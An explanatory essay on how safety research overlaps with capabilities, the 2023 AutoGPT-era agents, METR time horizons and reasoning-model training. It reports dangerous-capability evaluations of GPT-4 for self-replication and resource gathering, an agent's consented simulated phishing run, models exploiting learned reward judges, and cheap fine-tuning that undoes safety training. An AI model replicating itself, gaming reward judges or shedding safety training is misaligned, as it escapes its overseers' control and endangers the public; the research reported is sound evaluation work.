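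Overseers also need help judging difficult work, and anything that improves their judgements gives developers a better signal for training models or choosing among outputs. This should raise performance most when the model already produces some good answers but people can't easily identify them. It should do little when developers can use a complete, easily run test instead. Uesato and colleagues found roughly this for final answers on GSM8K. Oversight that only blocks bad actions, such as a monitor for sabotage, may even slow a system down.

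People who test models for dangerous abilities have to elicit those abilities fully, or they will underestimate the risk. A better elicitation method raises the test score, but it speeds up the rest of the field only if it is new, works on other tasks and becomes public. Familiar prompts and scaffolds add nothing to what developers can already do. Evaluators can also withhold details, as the evaluation group ARC Evals did in 2023 when it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

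Written reasoning gives a model working memory and gives people something to check. Asking for it should therefore improve both accuracy and oversight on problems with many dependent steps, but do little for accuracy on single-step questions. Training can also improve accuracy without improving the reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues took a model trained to imitate written solutions and rewarded it for right answers, its rate of wrong final answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its rate of flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, though that difference was too small to be reliable. A developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to keep the reasoning readable once unreadable reasoning works better.

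### How general the overlap is

These examples are all successes that people remember, so they can't show how often safety research raises capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined the overlap more systematically by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

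This correlation is good evidence that many safety tests measure general ability, but not that safety methods cause capability gains. A correlation across models mostly reflects how safety scores change as models become more capable. It also holds for many benchmarks but not all, which fits the view that the overlap depends on what a safety method requires a model to do.

TruthfulQA results suggest that such a correlation can also depend on how developers train the models. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size among the WebGPT models but not among the original GPT-3 models. If this holds more generally, a benchmark that separates safety from capability in base models may stop doing so after post-training.

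*Safetywashing* proposes that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general capability. By that standard, the accuracy gains from process supervision don't count as safety progress, but a lower rate of flawed reasoning among right answers would. Uesato and colleagues measured that rate; Lightman and colleagues did not. The standard may be too strict, though, since a method can both reduce risk and raise capability. A developer deciding whether to publish such a method needs to know how large each effect is.

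Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues more broadly that "practical alignment work is extremely accelerationist". He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, and few customers or investors would want a chatbot like Microsoft's Tay, which users could easily get to behave terribly. Nielsen concludes that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, and that treating the two as opposites is a mistake.

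Nielsen's argument is partly independent of the four mechanisms. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help it solve more problems, but it makes the model easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger models. On this view, even safety work that passes the test proposed in *Safetywashing* could speed up AI development. The argument is strongest for RLHF and similar work on products, and weaker for methods that nobody puts into a product. Nielsen doesn't estimate how large the acceleration is.

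He also doubts that the safety gained in exchange will last, because other people can use the same ideas with different aims. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The same cheap methods that bring out useful abilities can bring back the ones that safety training suppressed. Still, Nielsen calls the choice of whether to do practical alignment work a dilemma, since working on real systems is also the easiest way to learn how to make them safe.

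By 2026 some safety researchers were considering whether to deliberately accelerate certain AI abilities. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become able to take over safety research before they reach more dangerous milestones. They would prefer not to speed up those milestones but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. Wei Dai has suggested making AI systems better at strategy, so that they might recognise that improving themselves is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He notes that this could backfire if the systems are misaligned. A project at Redwood Research aims to measure and elicit conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy.

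One critic of these plans argues that the weaknesses holding back automated safety research also hold back automated AI research, because both need sound judgement on messy questions whose answers can't be checked. "Let's think step by step", the critic notes, also looked like a harmless way to elicit more careful thought, but it helped lead to reasoning models. The critic would rather work on alignment directly, since a model that is good at alignment research is of limited use if nobody can trust it, but concedes that direct alignment work can also raise capabilities, as RLHF did.

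The disagreement is about whether anyone can improve philosophical or strategic reasoning without improving research ability in general. The way verifiers work gives some reason to doubt it. Better judgement should help most where no easy test exists, and much of the work of choosing research directions has no such test. But the supporters' case requires only that safety work benefit more than other work. The critic says they would be persuaded by examples of a method that improved a narrow ability and had no wider use.

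## AutoGPT and the autonomous agents of 2023

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a group of safety evaluators test whether the model could act on its own. The group put GPT-4 inside a program that called it in a loop, and OpenAI described the test in the system card, a safety report it published with the model on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that used the same kind of loop to pursue any goal a user typed in. AutoGPT became famous within weeks, although it completed very few of the tasks people gave it. By November 2026, models in similar loops could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

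### The loop

AutoGPT was a scaffold and left GPT-4's parameters alone. Suppose a user wanted it to find three flour suppliers for a bakery and save their prices in a file. The program went through these steps:

1. The user typed in the goal. The program put it into a prompt, along with a list of commands that the model could use, such as searching the web, opening a page, writing a file or running code.
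2. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format. It split the goal into sub-tasks (search for suppliers, open their sites, record the prices), wrote out some reasoning and named one command to run next.
3. The program picked the command out of the reply and asked the user to approve it, unless the user had switched approval off.
4. The program ran the command, for instance by sending "wholesale flour prices" to a search engine.
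5. The program added the result to its record of the run. GPT-4 could read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program also stored earlier results separately and copied back the ones that seemed most relevant.
6. The program called GPT-4 again with the goal, the recent history and the retrieved memories. GPT-4 revised its plan and chose another command, and so on until it chose the command for ending the run.

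As Belcic explains in *What is AutoGPT?*, the program automated projects that would otherwise have needed many separate prompts from a person.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published a similar program called BabyAGI on 2 April, with code that GPT-4 had written for him. BabyAGI kept a queue of tasks. In each round, it called the model once to carry out the first task, once to propose new tasks based on the result, and once to reorder the queue. AutoGPT had no queue. Its plan was whatever GPT-4 had written in its latest reply, and a single call updated the plan and chose the next action. The original BabyAGI also had no tools and could carry out a task only by writing text about it, so if asked for flour prices, it would have had to recall or invent them.

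### A safety test as inspiration

The evaluators worked for ARC Evals, now called METR, and wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to new computers and cope with obstacles along the way. Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about this work, describes how the evaluators gave the model a task, watched how it failed, considered whether slightly different tools would have let it succeed, then supplied those tools and tried again.

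The system card very briefly described how the evaluators had combined GPT-4 with a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It reported that the versions they tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. Richards later told the evaluators that this description had inspired him. His account is much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between iterated amplification and chain-of-thought prompting. He might have had the idea anyway, since WebGPT had run a similar loop in 2021 and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had existed since October 2022.

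AutoGPT spread quickly. On 15 April, 16 days after its release, Fortune (2023) ran an explanatory article that used "AutoGPT" as the name for a whole category of software and called BabyAGI a popular example. A visitor to AutoGPT's Discord server said that people streamed their experiments there almost round the clock, and that the most common test was to tell the program to make paperclips, a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys humanity. By late May, researchers were using AutoGPT as a baseline for their own agents.

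### Mostly failing marks

The evaluators published a fuller set of tests that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. All four used the basic loop of reasoning, action and result, and three could also delegate work to sub-agents. Each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks once.

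All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's ten most-read articles. In total, the agents succeeded in 9 of 48 runs. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a small language model on a rented server.

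*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people but require some research, such as how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a particular acne trial. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps.

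| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT answered only one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly, a score of 0.4%. GPT-4 did better on those questions without tools, and AutoGPT took longer than a person on the easy questions. The test was probably not biased against AutoGPT, because one of its designers worked for AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the program's prompts or settings were partly responsible for the poor results. GPT-4's Level 1 score more than tripled when a person picked the tools for each question, so it could use tools to some extent, but AutoGPT gained little from them.

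### How long runs went wrong

Repetition was a common failure. For one of Kinniment and colleagues' agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended with the agent trying the same thing over and over. Every failed attempt stays in the prompt, and as identical attempts accumulate, another one becomes a more likely continuation. The evaluators also had the models always choose the most probable token to make the runs reproducible, which probably made the loops worse. They noted that small changes to sampling, fine-tuning or the scaffold might affect this behaviour.

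The agents also recovered poorly from errors. One wrongly concluded that its login details for the phone service were invalid, and another gave up looking for the details after one guess. The Claude agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed the scaffold's location without checking it, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

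The agents also lost information. When a prompt grew too long, the scaffold dropped the earliest actions. A sub-agent received only a message from the agent above it, and these messages often left out essentials such as passwords. In a simulated phishing attack on a Harvard student who had agreed to take part, the GPT-4 agent delegated the background research without mentioning Harvard. The sub-agent researched someone else with the same name, and the agent then wrote an email based on the wrong person's interests. It later made an unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The first serious mistake came near the start of a run that lasted more than a hundred actions.

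The formula pⁿ, which helps explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, also shows how severe this problem is. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 50-step task only about 8% of the time. With 99% reliability per step it succeeds about 61% of the time, and with 99.9% about 95%. At 95% reliability, the agent's chance of success falls below half at the 14th step, but it would complete a five-step demonstration 77% of the time, which may be why AutoGPT looked so promising in short clips.

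Agents can recover from mistakes, though. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and repairs four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%. The agents of 2023 made many mistakes, but their inability to recover did at least as much harm as the number of mistakes they made.

### A better scaffold in Minecraft

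*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent from the same spring, shows how much a scaffold could help with this. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. GPT-4 received a text description of the game rather than seeing the screen, and it wrote short programs that controlled the character.

The scaffold had three main parts. The first prompted GPT-4 to propose a next task that was neither too easy nor too hard, given what the character owned and had already achieved. The second ran the program that GPT-4 wrote for the task, returned any error messages, and had another copy of GPT-4 check whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, GPT-4 revised the program, for up to four rounds. The third was a library of the programs that passed the check, which later programs could reuse.

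These parts address compounding errors. The check stops the agent from mistaking a failed step for a success, and the library lets it reuse a long sequence that has already worked as a single step.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own Minecraft version of AutoGPT, which also ran on GPT-4. Voyager made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds of prompting, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, and its first iron tool after 21, compared with 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none. With Voyager's skill library, AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12.

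The researchers also removed parts of the scaffold to see which ones mattered. Voyager discovered 93% fewer kinds of item when tasks came in random order, and 73% fewer without the check on whether a task was complete. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the programs cut the number by about 82%, so the model mattered about as much as these parts of the scaffold. Each comparison rests on only a few runs, but the effects are too large to dismiss as noise.

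However, Minecraft is unusually forgiving for an agent, with advantages that a web-hosting company's sign-up form lacks. The game reports exactly what is missing ("I need: 2 more planks"), a failed attempt does little harm, and GPT-4's training data presumably included a great deal about how to play.

### The same loop around later models

METR has since developed a measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the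 agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models of November 2026 reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons have grown more than 300-fold since GPT-4.

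The agents behind these figures still work in a loop. METR picks a scaffold for each model from a list that includes developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and ReAct, a basic cycle of reasoning, action and result from 2022. ReAct is simpler than AutoGPT, so the agents of 2023 can't have been held back by too simple a loop. The models have changed far more than the loop has. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train them on long tasks whose results a program can check, which rewards a model for noticing mistakes and trying something else.

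The 300-fold figure exaggerates the early progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and GPT-4 started at the bottom of this easier range. But going from 30 minutes to 27 hours is still a 54-fold increase, and outside the easier range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

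The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times could plausibly make every time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters for claims about a single model's horizon, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

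A larger reservation is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas people gave AutoGPT goals like running a business. Agents have improved less on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group would expect of an employee.

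### Whether better engineering would have been enough

The growth in time horizons suggests that AutoGPT's idea was workable but needed more capable models than those available in 2023. A rival explanation is that AutoGPT was badly built and that a better scaffold could have made GPT-4 a capable agent that year.

Part of this is well supported. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) compares several systems on 300 GAIA questions whose answers are not public. GPT-4 alone scored 4% and AutoGPT 5%. FRIDAY, a later agent that also ran on GPT-4, scored 24%, and the paper's own multi-agent system scored 26%. A newer version of GPT-4 might explain a little of the difference, since GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 7%, but most of it must come from the scaffolds. A year after its release, AutoGPT therefore looked like a poor use of GPT-4. Voyager's results also support this conclusion, as does the opinion of the evaluators,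 who wrote in 2023 that scaffolding had not yet received much research effort and might improve rapidly.

The same GAIA results also show the limits of engineering. The two best systems answered only 6% of the Level 3 questions, which need the longest sequences of actions. Later models did far better overall. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the same general-purpose scaffold scored 50% on GAIA with GPT-4.1 and 65% with Claude Opus 4, so the 15 extra points came from the model. The rise from 26% to 65% is harder to interpret, because both the models and the scaffolds had changed and the later tests used GAIA's public questions, whose answers a model might have seen in training.

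On GAIA, then, better scaffolds may have contributed as much as better models. But GAIA questions take people only about 7 to 18 minutes, and the case for engineering gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a scaffold repaired four out of five mistakes made by the agent that errs on 5% of steps, the agent would complete most 50-step tasks but less than 1% of 500-step tasks. For it to complete even half of the 500-step tasks, the scaffold would have to repair about 97% of the mistakes, and in 2023 it would have had to rely largely on GPT-4 to find them. Minecraft and unit tests can reveal errors automatically, but most of the goals people gave AutoGPT had no such check.

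So there was a limited overhang in 2023. A skilled team could have built useful agents for jobs with a few dozen steps and clear feedback, and a few teams did. These results give no evidence that any scaffold could have given GPT-4 a horizon of a day.

In 2023, people disagreed about what would close the gap. Habryka wrote that AutoGPT "does not actually work" and that he knew of no natural task where dividing the work among sub-processes worked better than a good prompt, though he accepted Voyager as a good counterexample when someone raised it. He expected developers to get further by training models directly on long, complicated tasks. Christiano thought that chains of thought, simple ways of splitting up tasks, and tools would drive progress, and guessed that such end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He was right that agents would keep reasoning in text and using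 tools much as people do, but training mattered far more than he expected.

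## Reasoning models: training on the chain of thought

The agents of 2026 recover from mistakes far better than AutoGPT did, partly because developers now train models on their own chains of thought instead of only prompting for them. In the basic method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many chains of thought for a problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that reached the correct answer more probable. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model of this kind. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described it as applying "let's think step by step" both in training and in use.

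*STaR* had used only the successful chains in 2022. Reinforcement learning also learns from the failed ones, by making them less probable.

### One update, worked through

OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so the best account of the method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave their first reasoning model, R1-Zero, no worked solutions after pretraining. They used a fixed prompt to instruct it to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. It received one reward for keeping to this format and another for a correct answer, which a program checked by reading the final number or running the code on test cases.

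The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and A_i is called the advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to the bakery problem correctly answer 3 boxes, and a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

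| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training then adjusts the parameters θ to increase, in simplified form,

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ ρ_i A_i ] − β · KL

G is the group size, here 16. ρ_i is the probability of response i under the adjusted parameters, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. J rises when responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages become less probable. The full version also limits how much a single update can raise J by changing ρ_i. As in InstructGPT, the KL term penalizes drift from a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed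 the drift without limiting how far it could eventually go.

A rare success has the largest effect, so an answer the model finds once in 16 attempts can become its usual one. But if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO also needs fewer computing resources than PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-written response will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

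The method gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a chain reaches the right answer through a bad step, training reinforces that step too. Uesato and colleagues had already measured this weakness. Guo and colleagues still decided against a learned judge of the reasoning, because models exploit such judges in long training runs and retraining the judge takes compute. They saw this exploitation with a learned reward model for helpfulness. In one run, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming.

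### o1 and R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. Its main example was AIME, a mathematics exam for strong US high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% and GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, solved 9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Accuracy improved steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute used to think about each problem. Human testers greatly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks, which is much the same pattern as chain-of-thought prompting had shown.

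DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its parameters. These are Guo and colleagues' figures, with o1 in its December 2024 version.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Codeforces rating (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 39.2% | 59.1% | 1134 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |
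| o1 | 79.2% | 75.7% | 2061 |

R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME and reached 77.9% after 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at problems. The low starting score makes the gain look larger than it was, because DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%.

R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common, and "wait", almost absent at first, became frequent after step 8,000. Nobody had given the model examples of checking its work. Training rewarded only correct answers and proper format, but the model presumably got more answers right when it caught its own errors.

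The text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then rewarded it for staying in one language, which slightly lowered its scores. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which were reasoning from an earlier version, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Readable reasoning also matters for safety because people can monitor it.

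Some people suspected that R1 had learned its reasoning from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, but say they didn't add any deliberately. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an outside researcher, Tunstall, who couldn't completely rule out that R1 had learned from them, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method probably worked without such help.

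Both models are now outdated. Reasoning is standard in new releases, and METR estimates the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

### Whether the base model could already do it

Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that bringing it out requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. If so, this training is a form of elicitation. Researchers test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

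A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the model nearly always fails on a single attempt but succeeds 92% of the time within 256. If reinforcement learning raises p to 50%, the success rate at k = 1 rises from 1% to 50%, but at k = 256 it rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, because the base model could already find the answer. If training made solvable a problem that the base model could never solve, the trained model should stay ahead however large k gets.

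Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME, the base models could solve almost every problem that their trained counterparts could.

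Training can raise a model's score at one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a model might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero by favouring the approach that works on A. The average score at one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the score at one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Less varied output explained only part of the loss, since the trained model still trailed the base model when the researchers made its sampling more random.

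They found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from chains of thought written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on R1's output scored well above its base model at every k they tested. A distilled model can learn new reasoning from the stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning can only select from what the model itself produces.

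In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the base model could already solve all 29 of the newly solved grade-school problems within 64 attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' main result. The paper also identified directions in a related model's internal activity that training had strengthened, mostly ones connected with formatting and the start of new steps. Adding these directions to the original model, without training it, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, about as high as training had brought it. Accuracy under lenient marking changed much less. Some of the gain in this kind of experiment therefore comes from presenting answers in a way that the checking program accepts, and R1-Zero's low starting score may partly reflect answers that were not presented that way.

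### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense, and this matters more as k grows. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of solving any given problem in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The bakery problem is even easier to guess, since the number of boxes must be small. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it on each attempt, 64 attempts will almost always include the right answer.

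Guessing also favours the model that gives more varied answers, usually the base model, so it could produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. They checked by reading chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably doesn't explain the main finding, though the hand checks covered few problems.

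The opposite worry is that a large enough k makes the test meaningless, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem is informative only if k is small enough for someone to run that many attempts.

### Problems just out of reach

The benchmarks in these tests resemble material that appears often in base models' pretraining data, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all of the training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths. An answer counted only if every step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

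On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score at one attempt but never raised pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed even with 128 attempts. The training problems had to be at what Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence, hard for the model but not beyond it.

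The base model also needed some exposure to the subject matter during pretraining. On problems set in a new kind of story, reinforcement learning failed if that kind had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked well if it had made up 1%.

This helps to reconcile the results, although it comes from tiny models in an artificial world. It also shows how hard it can be to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. The models already knew every operation and learned to string more of them together. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will complete an 18-step problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 15% of the time. By the pass@128 test this is a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at familiar steps.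 On tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as those METR gives to agents, improvements of this kind could matter far more than results on short mathematics problems suggest.

The order of training may matter as well. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points in pretraining. Applied directly to the base model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but when they first fine-tuned the model on written solutions, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones in mathematics without any fine-tuning in between. The two results are compatible if the overtaking happens only beyond 32 attempts, which Bansal's group didn't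 test.

Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could raise single-attempt accuracy from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, though some runs at that stage did not improve. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large. Pretraining data may therefore limit this technique more than model size does.

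### A few decisions per answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, examines which changes in a model's output produce the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers compared a base model with 4 billion parameters with a version they had trained this way. Training raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, so the words themselves seem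 to matter less than where the model uses them.

The mixed system also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The system isn't a practical substitute, because it has to run both models for every token.

These results fit the idea that training mostly changes which existing abilities a model uses, and when. But the trained model still supplied a lot of tokens, about 250 (4%) of the 6,217 in the mixed system's average answer, and nobody found a simple rule that could have chosen them equally well.

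Together, the experiments suggest that short reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, but that training on suitably hard problems can extend what a model can do. The models were far smaller than frontier models and were trained for much less time, so it would be risky to infer that the models of late 2026 can do only what their base models could.

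### From a cheap stage to a large one

Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1, including data preparation, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had earlier estimated that the reinforcement learning behind R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining the base model. DeepSeek's own figure is about 5% of that pretraining cost. Neither figure includes the research that came first, and final training runs make up a minority of companies' research compute.

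Spending on reasoning training grew quickly because the gains were so large. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, though that figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage, and released o3 four months after o1. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

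Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods could replace roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining, so OpenAI could build GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and still get better results on many tasks. Epoch AI also pointed out that post-training compute couldn't keep growing this quickly, because a stage that takes 1% of the compute budget can grow tenfold with little effect on the total, but one that takes half can grow only about as fast as the budget.

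Toby Ord has made the most detailed argument that these training costs are smaller than the cost of running the model. He split a reasoning model's improvement into the gain it shows when its answers are as short as the base model's and the further gain from writing more. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the first was 6 percentage points and the second was 28, with chains of thought up to 30 times as long. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make good use of more thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer.

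Ord also compared the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases added little to total training compute while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. But Ord judged from a chart that xAI showed with its Grok 4 model in July 2025 that xAI was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

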